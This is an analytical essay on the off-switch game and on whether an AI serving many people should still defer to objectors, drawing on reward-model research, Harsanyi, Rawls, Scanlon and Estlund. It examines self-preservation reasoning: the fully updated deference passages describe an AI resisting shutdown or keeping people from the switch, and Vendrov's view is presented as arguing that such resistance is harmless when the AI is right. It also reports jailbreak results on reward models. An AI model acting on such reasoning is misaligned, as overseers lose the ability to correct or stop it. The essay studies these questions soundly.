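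The theorems that favour deference assume that the AI has the right beliefs about what people might want. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, and an AI that is malfunctioning is unlikely to have the right beliefs. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small module that programmers can verify, and to work even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. The sign error is an extreme example, but Carey argues that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem. If an AI serves millions of people, one such mistake would affect how it interprets all of them.

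### An AI that avoids or distrusts answers

Neth gives two reasons why an AI with a sensible model might still not defer. It may not value learning, or it may think that people's answers are misleading.

The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Some philosophers prefer decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, and a designer might want a cautious AI to follow one. An agent that follows such a rule sometimes prefers not to receive free information, because it gives extra weight to the risk that the information will mislead it.

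Suppose an AI scores an action by starting from the worst possible result and adding each improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. It is considering an action with a 60% chance of making Alice better off by 3 and a 40% chance of making her worse off by 2. Acting scores −2 + 0.6² × 5 = −0.2, so the AI would shut down, which scores 0.

Suppose the AI could ask Alice, whose answer is right only 55% of the time. If she approved, the chance of a gain would rise to 65% and the score to about +0.09, so the AI would act. But before asking, it sees an 18% chance of being misled into losing 2, a 49% chance of getting nothing and a 33% chance of gaining 3. This scores −2 + 0.82² × 2 + 0.33² × 3 = −0.33. The AI would rather not ask, because it expects a weak answer to persuade it. In the region, an AI like this might refuse to hold a vote that could reveal its shared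 error.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain that it will update by conditional probability, but Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real AI could at best approximate it. An advanced AI would probably know that, as a physical system, it can fail to update correctly. If it gives that failure any probability, then in some situations it will maximise expected utility by turning down free information.

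Misleading answers can stop an AI deferring even if it values learning, as a 2% chance of a wrong answer did in Neth's example of the confident Rob, whose belief about the hotel ran from −10 to 90. More generally, let ε be the probability that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers. If she would like the hotel, she approves with probability 1 − ε and gains 45 on average. If she would dislike it, she approves with probability ε and loses 5 on average. Deferring is therefore worth

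0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should defer only if ε is below about 1.2%. The limit falls quickly as he becomes more confident. If only 1% of his range lay below zero, an error rate of about one in 10,000 would be enough to make him book without asking. In the first hotel case, where 40% of the range was below zero, he would defer even with an error rate of up to 31%.

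Even a small chance of error can also be reason enough for the AI not to defer to the public's verdict. In the region with κ = 1, the AI should defer to a vote of everyone only if it thinks the chance of a reversed result, perhaps through fraud, is below about 7%. If κ is 0.5, the limit is about 0.4%.

Neth accepts that ignoring unreliable answers is reasonable if the AI's prior is reasonable, but with a strange prior, the same reasoning can lead to terrible decisions. The off-switch game was supposed to make AI safe without anyone having to specify people's preferences correctly, but specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth applies this to an example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An AI that was confident in the plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers would go ahead without asking.

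### How reward models combine people

Companies that train chatbots also pool evidence about many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices. Further training then steers the chatbot towards responses with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of preferring response a to response b is

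1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r is the score. This is the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for one error-prone person, but companies fit it to the choices of many people at once.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what such a model learns when annotators disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the comparisons but isn't in the model's data, including who made each comparison. In their example, a chatbot that helps students apply to college asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

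Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 unit by seeing the grant information, while the other 20% each gain 10. Showing it produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user. But users prefer the other content in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the grant information 1.39 points lower. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of that figure is about 0.025. The model's estimate is 55 standard errors from zero and has the wrong sign. More comparisons would shrink the standard error without correcting the sign.

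The score would be the same if all the data came from one person who chose the other content 80% of the time, so this kind of reward model can't distinguish disagreement between people from error.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are many possible responses, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This can give the same ranking as average utility, for instance if people's differences from the average follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. That condition fails for the grant information, which matters a lot to a few people and very little to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited data.

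Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter b determines how closely each person's choices follow her own utilities. (They write it as β, but a larger value here means fewer mistakes.) If each user makes one comparison, they prove that every method has a distortion of at least

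(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

With b = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses correctly more than 99% of the time. The minimum distortion is still about 2.5, so for some populations any method would deliver only about 40% of the best possible average.

Some methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion is about b/2, roughly the minimum, while RLHF's is at least about b. Developers also keep a chatbot close to its original version during training, and under that constraint RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with b. It can be unlimited if the two responses in a comparison aren't sampled independently.

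These are worst cases, and typical populations may do much better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The important result for the off-switch game is that even unlimited comparisons don't guarantee the right average. Adding more annotators of the same kind doesn't close the gap, so it acts like a shared error.

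### Disagreement that averaging hides

Treating disagreement as noise can do harm because most of it isn't noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as unclear tasks or differences in preferred style, which more careful annotators would not remove. Standard reward models and language models acting as judges both failed to account for these disagreements.

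Averaging can also make a model too confident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) focuses on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each social media post. The results suggest that reducing the annotators' judgments to a single label makes a model overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. The evidence covers only this boundary in one dataset and one kind of language model, BERT-base. A two-to-one split might also mean that someone misread the post. The paper presents the extension to reward models as an untested hypothesis.

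The choice of annotators can introduce another shared error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't optimise society's preferences. In the neighbourhood of 100 households, suppose 70% of the AI's sample came from the households that gain 3 units, instead of the true 60%. As the sample grew, the AI's estimate of the average would approach 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 instead of the true value of 1.

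Broader recruitment would help with this error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes PRISM, a project that gathered preferences from 1,500 participants in 75 countries and found that those preferences were subjective and depended on context. But a model would still need a way to combine the preferences. *Hidden Consensus* also cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups.

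Adding people can make it harder to justify giving each response a single score. Three people might rank three responses so that a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C and a majority prefers C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, for preferences in general, the chance of such a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. Average utilities are numbers, so they can't form a cycle. An AI that knew how much each person cared would therefore not have this problem, but one that knows only which responses people prefer may have it.

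### Models that keep the disagreement

Some newer reward models record how much people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of possible utilities instead of one score. They tested these models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The models weren't given the standard used for each pair.

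The tests included "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of these prompts when trained only on harmlessness data, 52.4% when trained only on helpfulness data, and 25.1% when trained on both.

The new models' outputs showed that information was missing. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for an estimated 89% of the variation in utility after training on helpfulness alone and 77% after training on harmlessness alone, but only 53% after training on the combined data.

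Siththaranjan and colleagues then judged each response by the 1st percentile of its range instead of its average. In another version of the model, this cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness. An AI that judged the traffic plan this way would assign it a utility of about −22 and leave the traffic alone, much like an AI that maximises the lowest utility.

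These ranges describe the spread, s, not the remaining uncertainty, τ. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that their models needn't settle on a single value even with infinite data, because people would still differ. So a model could output a wide range of utilities even when an AI that maximises the average has no reason to defer.

Comparisons also don't fully determine these ranges. In the simplest version, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their means divided by their combined standard deviation, so doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by adding coarse labels of how good each response is.

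The same paper lists ensembles, in which several reward models score each response, as another way to represent uncertainty. Disagreement among the models can indicate that the data are inconclusive. But if all the models were trained on data from the same unrepresentative annotators, they could agree and still be wrong, like Dietrich and List's jurors.

Another approach is to keep annotators' judgments separate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes methods that use information about annotators to learn separate rewards for groups or individuals. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a small set of basic reward functions and giving each annotator a personal mixture of them before any collective decision. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends recording who disagrees with whom, about what and how confidently,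 before deciding how a system should respond. An AI with such records would be less likely to mistake disagreement for error. It would also have better information about who its objectors were, which in the off-switch game makes it less willing to defer to them.

### How closely chatbots resemble the model

The AI in the off-switch game has explicit beliefs about people's utilities, calculates Δ and acts on the result. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. A standard reward model produces a score but doesn't measure how uncertain that score is. A chatbot trained on those scores may stop when a user objects simply because annotators preferred responses that stopped, and this behavior needn't fade as the reward model sees more data.

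The annotators' choices may not be preferences in the game's sense either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies usually ask annotators whether a response meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, and seldom ask what they would want for themselves. A reward model trained on their answers learns an approximation of that standard, so the total may not reflect how well people's lives would go.

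The robot in the off-switch game most closely resembles a system that uses a reward model's score to decide whether to act or ask. If the system treats the score as the truth, it behaves as if τ were zero, like the robot that kept a single best estimate in the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues. The evidence from reward models therefore supports the claim that pooled data can make a system confident and wrong about the average, but it doesn't show that present chatbots stop deferring for the reason the off-switch game gives.

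### Uncertainty about whose preferences count for how much

An AI could know every person's preferences exactly and still be unsure how to combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that AI researchers often use to justify adding up preferences. If everyone, including the AI, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

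U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. He argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of becoming anyone would weigh everyone equally. Even equal weights require a common scale for different people's utilities, which their choices don't reveal. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot can learn a utility function from preferences only up to order-preserving transformations.

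Suppose the traffic AI knows that 60 households would gain 3 units each and 40 would lose 2 each, but is unsure whether the losses should have a weight of 1 or 3, which it considers equally likely. The total is then either 180 − 80 = +100 or 180 − 240 = −60, so acting at once is worth +20 on average. A random household would approve 60% of the time whichever weight was right, so deferring to it is worth only 0.6 × 20 = 12, and Δ is −8 for the neighbourhood as a whole. Deferring to someone who knew the right weight would be worth 50, and Δ would be +30. An objector on the noisy street can tell the AI that she would lose from the plan, but it already knows that, and it can't learn from her refusal how much her loss should count.

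## If the AI is right about the aggregate, should it still stop for objectors?

Suppose the AI's total for the 100 households is right, including the weights. Moving the traffic would gain them a total of 100 units, but the woman on the noisy street would still press the switch. The AI can't learn anything by deferring to her, because it already knows how much she would lose. It might still owe her the decision, just as a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help still needs the consent of a patient who knows nothing about surgery.

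The off-switch theorems support deference only as a way for the AI to learn. Δ has no term for anything the AI owes an objector, so the theorems don't settle the moral and political question of whether the AI may go ahead when Δ is negative.

### The case for going ahead

Anyone who thinks the AI should stop has to justify that to the 60 households that would gain from the plan. Those who think it should continue can argue that the loss of deference does no harm as long as the estimate is right, because the AI stops obeying individuals only when obeying them would make people worse off in total, and it can still listen to them.

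This argument needs a reason to add up utilities, and the main one is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem is about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its first premise is that the people and the AI all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Each must have a ranking that can compare any two prospects and isn't circular. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both must never change which is better, and a small enough chance of a worse outcome must never outweigh a definite improvement. The second premise, the ex-ante Pareto principle, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

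Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a simple coin-toss argument to prove that overall value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose Ann's household is on the street that becomes quieter and Bob's is on the street that gets the cars. We can compare two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings both Ann's gain and Bob's loss, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only Ann's gain, and tails brings only Bob's loss.

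Ann has a 50% chance of her gain either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of his loss either way. Neither has any reason to prefer one gamble, so by the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good overall. If V is overall value and V is zero when nothing changes, then

½V(both) = ½V(Ann's gain alone) + ½V(Bob's loss alone)

Doubling each side gives V(both) as a sum. When a change affects only Ann, the Pareto principle makes the overall ranking follow hers, so V is her utility times a fixed weight. The same holds for Bob, and the argument extends to any number of people. The AI only has to be able to rank outcomes in which Ann gets quiet without the cars going past Bob's house, even though no real traffic plan could produce them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights by adding the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

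The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves everyone and warns that any alternative to adding utilities can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every person. Giving each household a veto is one such alternative. Suppose the AI will propose 50 traffic plans for 100 households, and each plan gives 3 units to 60 households chosen at random and takes 2 from the other 40. Before the first plan, every household expects to gain 1 unit per plan, or 50 in total, and only about one in 700 will end up worse off. If any objector can stop a plan, none goes ahead and every household loses its expected 50 units.

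The example depends on losses falling at random. If the same 40 households lose every time because they live beside the only wide road, they each end up 100 units worse off and would have preferred the veto from the start.

### What the theorem leaves open

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorems describe how people rank risks and needn't measure how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Harsanyi also needs to assume that utility rises linearly with well-being.

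Suppose utility is instead the square root of well-being, so that a unit matters more to someone who has little. Each of the 100 households starts with 2 units of well-being, and the plan raises 60 of them to 5 and lowers the other 40 to zero. Total well-being rises by 100, but the sum of the square roots falls from about 141 to 134, so an AI that maximised that sum would reject the plan. A household that didn't know which street it would be on would also reject it, since its expected utility would fall from 1.41 to 1.34. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who is cautious about risks to well-being should also give priority to people who are badly off.

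Summing the square roots changes which plans the AI carries out, but it doesn't give anyone back the power to switch the AI off. The AI would still be adding numbers across people, and once it was certain of the total, it would lose its reason to defer to a household whose number fell.

Other critics reject the premises. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the overall ranking should be able to account for fairness. If the cars must go down one of two identical streets, the total is the same whether the AI picks a street or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin is fairer. The theorem also requires people to have the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Suppose everyone supports a plan because the residents of each street expect the cars to use the other one. The Pareto principle requires the AI to approve the plan, even though the AI knows that one street's residents are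 wrong.

Even if all its premises are true, the theorem establishes only how to rank outcomes, which leaves open who should act on the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule a system uses to combine people's answers from the standard by which its results are right or wrong. A utilitarian could therefore want an AI that obeys votes, if AIs that act on their own calculations of total utility tend to produce less of it.

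### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more general worry about an AI whose deference depends on uncertainty, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. It arises even when the AI serves only one person. The problem challenges the idea behind the off-switch game, that an AI unsure of its goal has reason to let people who know more about that goal shut it down.

For example, suppose there are three equally likely goals, and pursuing the right one is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. If the AI guesses, the expected value is about 33. If it lets people shut it down, they pursue the right goal themselves, but less ably, for a value of 50. The AI does better than either by staying on, watching people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal, which is worth nearly 100.

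The original off-switch game has no such option, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about it. The AI in the earlier city example also has this option. After it has observed one household, its best estimate is +1 with an uncertainty of 10, and letting a second household decide is worth about 3.3 units per household. Observing everyone before deciding is worth about 4.5. If the second household's switch would also end the survey, the AI has a reason to keep that household away from the switch, even though the AI is still very uncertain and Δ is positive.

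Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI would predict that it will eventually learn all it can and then act without interference. This gives it a reason to protect its ability to do so now, so it may resist shutdown long before it is confident.

Making the AI believe that watching people can't reveal its goal wouldn't fix the problem. The AI was willing to shut down because it thought people would serve that goal better than it would, and it would no longer have a reason to think so. Uncertainty that no observation can resolve also has little effect on behaviour, because the AI averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had a fixed goal. The traffic AI that couldn't learn how much weight to give the 40 households' losses was in this position, and its Δ was negative.

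*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The people want to shut it down, and tell it that it will never be sure of the colour unless it lets them. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, and carries on, because it was uncertain only about the colour and not about its actual mistake, the goal of making paperclips.

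### Russell, Vendrov and Christiano

In an exchange with Yudkowsky reported in the same article, Russell answered that an AI could be certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. With a broad prior, it would move gradually towards the truth and act cautiously on the way. It would also ask permission to keep observing if that might do harm. He added that if the AI settled on a utility function only 0.1% away from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

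Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects every learning rule anyone can write today to end up far from what people value. An AI with a perfect rule still wouldn't let anyone switch it off, though nobody would need to. The article concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

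Ivan Vendrov defends Russell's approach by considering an AI that gives some probability to what people really want, and that resists shutdown after learning all it can. If the AI is right that shutdown would be worse for people by their own standards, its resistance does them no harm. If it is wrong, something has given it false beliefs, perhaps a programming error, and such an error could defeat almost any approach to safety. Vendrov concludes that the trouble comes from bad priors and from competitive pressure to build AIs that act effectively before AIs with accurate beliefs, rather than from deference.

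Paul Christiano replies that many researchers want a switch precisely to protect against bad priors. They doubt that anyone can write down a learning procedure that reaches the right answer even with unlimited data. They hoped that a correctable AI would make such a procedure unnecessary, but Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about utility can't remove the need for one. By setting the prior aside, Vendrov therefore leaves out the problem they had in mind. Christiano allows that someone could still be optimistic if an AI is far from having learned everything. He also thinks an AI might learn to be correctable from more limited training about what people want, in which case fully updated deference might not matter much.

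Defenders of Russell's approach can also say that a good learner treats a very surprising protest as a sign that its model is missing something. In the region with ten million people, the AI that makes no allowance for shared error assigns a probability of about 10⁻²³ to the plan being bad on average. If more than half the region objected, even a one-in-a-million suspicion that its whole model was wrong would far outweigh that figure. This works if the AI keeps such a suspicion and can invent a better model. It doesn't help a single objector, because the AI already expected 4.6 million people to object.

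### A correct target and a conflict that remains

Everyone in this debate discusses one person, or humanity as if it were one person. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explicitly sets aside the fact that there is more than one human. With only one person, Vendrov can say that an AI with true beliefs resists shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for that person. In the neighbourhood, the AI's beliefs are true, but shutdown would be good for 40 of the households, so the AI harms them by resisting, even though resisting is better for the neighbourhood as a whole.

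Russell's reassurance about small errors is also weaker when an AI serves many people. Suppose a city of 100,000 households could gain an average of 1 unit each, or 100,000 in total. An AI that achieved 99.9% of that would fall short by 100 units, and the whole shortfall could land on one household.

An AI also reaches the limit sooner when it serves many people. Christiano is optimistic partly because AIs may remain uncertain for a long time. That may be realistic for one person's wishes, which change and depend on context, but in the city, the AI lost its reason to defer to a single household after observing only nine others.

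If nobody can check the AI's estimate, people need a working switch in case the estimate is wrong. Even a strict utilitarian would want the AI to defer for that reason. If the estimate is right, there is no error to correct, so an objector who wants the AI to stop has to argue that she is owed something.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously. One person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because she gets both. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, where some people take the losses and others get the gains.

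A household that lost 2 units in each of 40 noisy weeks and gained 3 in each of 60 quiet weeks would gain 100 units overall. If those losses and gains were spread across 100 households instead, no household would gain 100 units, and the 40 on the noisy street would get nothing in return for their losses.

Rawls's complaint closely fits the mathematics of the off-switch game, because the mathematics treats a crowd of people who disagree as one person who makes mistakes. The AI discounts a person's objection as if it were a mistake by some larger person who wanted the plan.

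Harsanyi's defenders reply that their approach starts from individuals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto principle as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes overall value depend only on what is good for each person and leaves out any separate interest of the state. The 60 households are also made up of separate people, and stopping the plan denies each household a quieter street.

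The disagreement is about the step with the coin. Ann and Bob each face the same chances in both gambles, but in the first, Bob's loss always comes with Ann's gain, while in the second the two never happen together. Someone who thinks it is a special wrong to impose a loss on Bob for Ann's benefit will say that the first gamble is worse. That person has to reject either the Pareto principle for risky prospects or expected utility for the overall ranking, and each rejection has drawbacks. Without the Pareto principle, for instance, the AI might refuse a gamble that everybody wanted to take.

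### What could each person reasonably reject?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism judges acts by whether they can be justified, rather than by their total benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts an act as wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". A person may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for a single individual. *Justifiability to each person* (Parfit, 2003) calls this the individualist restriction. It prevents small benefits to many people from together outweighing one person's serious loss.

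In the example of the 100 households, a household on the noisy street can complain that the plan leaves it 2 units worse off. A household on the other street can complain that a principle against such plans leaves it 3 units worse off. If only the size of the largest individual complaint matters, the second complaint is stronger, and the AI should move the traffic. Scanlon's test then goes against the objector, as does adding up everyone's gains and losses.

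She would win if her loss were much larger. Suppose 99 households would gain 3 each and one would lose 50, perhaps because its only entrance opens onto the new route. The total is +247, but none of the others has a complaint as strong as hers. The same test can favour a plan that almost everyone opposes. If one household would gain 3 and 99 would lose 2 each, the total is −195, but the plan would go ahead because the one household would miss out on 3 without it, and no other household would lose more than 2 with it.

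Parfit criticises the restriction because, when a rescuer can save either one person or several, it may require giving everyone an equal chance of rescue, so that fewer people live on average. If the choice is between saving one person and saving five, a coin toss saves three on average. Parfit also argues that the restriction deals badly with cases where some people start out worse off than others. In the neighbourhood, it might matter a great deal whether the noisy street was already the poorest.

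Scanlon's test also gives an objector less control than a switch would. It depends on whether she *could reasonably* reject a principle, which her actual refusal doesn't settle. An AI that was certain her refusal was unreasonable could go ahead and still claim to follow Scanlon.

### Rights, and the problem that every policy has losers

A right can make an actual refusal decisive. Robert Nozick described rights as constraints on what anyone may do to a person, and Ronald Dworkin as trumps over collective goals. If the plan required the AI to take a strip of someone's garden, her refusal would matter because the garden was hers, even if the AI had predicted it perfectly. The AI would need to ask for her consent because that consent would make the act permissible, and this reason to defer doesn't weaken as τ falls.

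Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories. If asked, most users may say they would enjoy it. The developers could still let copyright holders refuse, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone might prefer such a policy after thinking it through.

A household may have a right to safe access, or to some limit on noise at night, but few people would say it has a right to stop others driving along a public street. Rights would therefore protect some of the 40 households against some versions of the plan, and the rest would bear a loss that violates no right.

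If anyone who would lose from a plan could veto it, almost no plan could go ahead. Even if each household had only a 1% chance of losing, a neighbourhood of 100 would contain at least one loser 63% of the time, and the region of ten million would contain about 100,000. A veto for everyone would also protect those who benefit from the present arrangement. The off-switch game sets the value of shutdown at zero, which makes it look neutral, but 60 households would object to leaving the traffic where it is.

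Compensation can reduce the problem. If each of the 60 winners gave up about 1.67 units and each of the 40 losers received 2.5, every household would gain from the plan and nobody would want to press the switch. This assumes that units can pass between households without losing value. An AI that maximises the total has no reason to arrange these transfers, because they leave the total at +100, but an AI that needs the losers' agreement does have a reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can see an agreement as fair when it compensates someone for a harm.

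### Who is entitled to decide?

Some philosophers think the AI owes deference to a procedure in which the objector has a say, even if the AI knows best. In a debate at Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows what should be done has the right to rule.

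Estlund points out that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, and expertise can't replace it. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other justification. He thinks the justification must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another, but a view can qualify even if it's mistaken. Reasonable people will always dispute who the experts are, so expertise can't justify anyone's rule over them.

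Estlund thinks fairness can't fully explain why votes matter, since tossing a coin is also fair and much easier. A vote has authority partly because it tends to produce better decisions than a coin toss, though it needn't be the most accurate method available. He compares it with a jury trial. Within limits, the verdict binds the jailer and any would-be vigilante even when the jury is wrong, so a jailer who privately believes a prisoner is innocent may not just release him.

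Estlund separates reasons to obey from reasons to believe. If someone already knows the answer, the result of a vote may give her no good reason to change her mind, but it can still give her a moral reason to comply. An AI with τ close to zero is in the same position. It would learn nothing from the vote, so the off-switch calculation gives it no reason to hold one, but on Estlund's view it should still obey the result.

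A vote gives the objector influence without a veto. The table compares four ways to decide about plans for 100 households.

| Plan | Add up utilities | Compare the largest single complaints | Majority vote | Any household can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gain 3, 40 lose 2 | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead | stop |
| 99 gain 3, 1 loses 50 | go ahead | stop | go ahead | stop |
| 40 gain 3, 60 lose 1 | go ahead | go ahead | stop | stop |
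| 1 gains 3, 99 lose 2 | stop | go ahead | stop | stop |

The woman on the noisy street loses whether the neighbourhood votes or the AI adds up everyone's gains and losses. To be protected, a household that would lose 50 units needs a right that the majority can't override. In the third plan, the AI would have to accept a decision that leaves the neighbourhood 60 units worse off.

### Objections to democratic authority

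In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues, against Estlund, that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's acceptability test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, contends that Estlund's argument doesn't block every form of rule by the knowledgeable, although greater expertise doesn't necessarily justify greater authority.

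Jason Brennan rejects the charge of fallacy. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him as saying that the fallacy is to treat expertise as sufficient for power over others. His own argument is that ignorant or irrational voters shouldn't have power over other people. For the AI, this would be a reason to discount residents' votes on questions they don't understand, such as how a junction affects traffic across the city. It is a much weaker reason to discount their votes on how badly the noise would affect them.

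In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) argues against rule by experts without relying on Estlund's test. He defines authority as the power to impose duties on others at will, so that they must act because the authority says so. Expertise could justify such power if obeying the expert helped people do what they already had reason to do. But obeying helps only if people can reliably tell who the expert is, and it doesn't help if that is as hard as judging the question themselves.

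Residents would find it very hard to tell whether the AI's estimate was right. The AI would report the same confidence whether it had correctly ruled out shared error or wrongly ignored it, so its confidence gives a resident little reason to obey. If outside checks on its forecasts became good enough, Viehoff's objection would weaken, but Estlund's would remain as long as reasonable people could dispute the results.

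Viehoff also remarks that if experts deserve respect, people could show it by listening carefully to them. Residents could likewise listen carefully to the AI without deferring to it. They could also choose an expert for an office whose powers are justified by something other than expertise. An AI that managed traffic on those terms would have only the powers of the office, however much it knew, and would have to stop when the rules of the office required it.

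### Agreement instead of a total

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether there is a correct total for the AI to be right about. People find some options impossible to compare even in their own lives, and comparisons between people are harder still. Some are easy, such as weighing one person's severe illness against another's inconvenience of wearing a mask. But each comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory doesn't supply.

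The outcome that is best for a person can also differ from the one they think is best when they consider everyone. In the neighbourhood, a resident might lose 2 units from the plan and still think the city should go ahead.

Even if the total is meaningful, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues oppose having one powerful AI maximise it for humanity. They argue that the planning would be computationally intractable, that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and that a developer who did build one would concentrate enormous power and probably impose its own values. They would prefer many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. A traffic AI might have to keep lorries off residential streets at night and give notice of any change. An objector could then point to a broken rule without having to show that the total was wrong.

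Defenders of aggregation can answer that negotiated rules will have losers too, and that people may not agree on any rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can usually agree on rules more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. When an AI has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each run their own AI. Traffic is harder because a neighbourhood can't send the same cars down two streets at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that disagreement is more dangerous when an AI seriously harms other people.

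They also suggest that an AI could follow rules that people *would* agree to if they negotiated, which would save a great deal of time. But this could bring back the problem that a switch was supposed to solve. The AI would have to estimate what people would agree to, and pooled evidence could make it nearly certain of the answer while many of them still objected. An agreement that people have actually made binds the AI because they made it, however well the AI could have predicted it.

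## Which arrangements could keep deference when uncertainty has gone?

Suppose the AI for the region of ten million people is certain that its traffic plan would benefit residents by an average of 1 unit each, with the same spread of 10. If it gave one random resident the off switch, it would expect to lose 0.46 units per person. It will defer only if its designers give it a reason to accept that loss. The designers also have to decide who holds the switch.

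### Keeping the AI unsure

One option is to prevent the AI from ever becoming certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how a designer might do this by programming the robot to treat its readings of people's preferences as much noisier than they are. In their simulations, this made the robot less useful. At the extreme, a robot with no information about what its customer wants can't choose which action to propose.

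In the region, the AI would have to treat its exact readings of 10,000 people as if they came from only eight before deferring to one resident came out better in its own calculation. A random resident would then have a 46% chance of stopping a plan worth 10 million units. The expected loss would still be 4.6 million units, but the AI's calculation would no longer show it.

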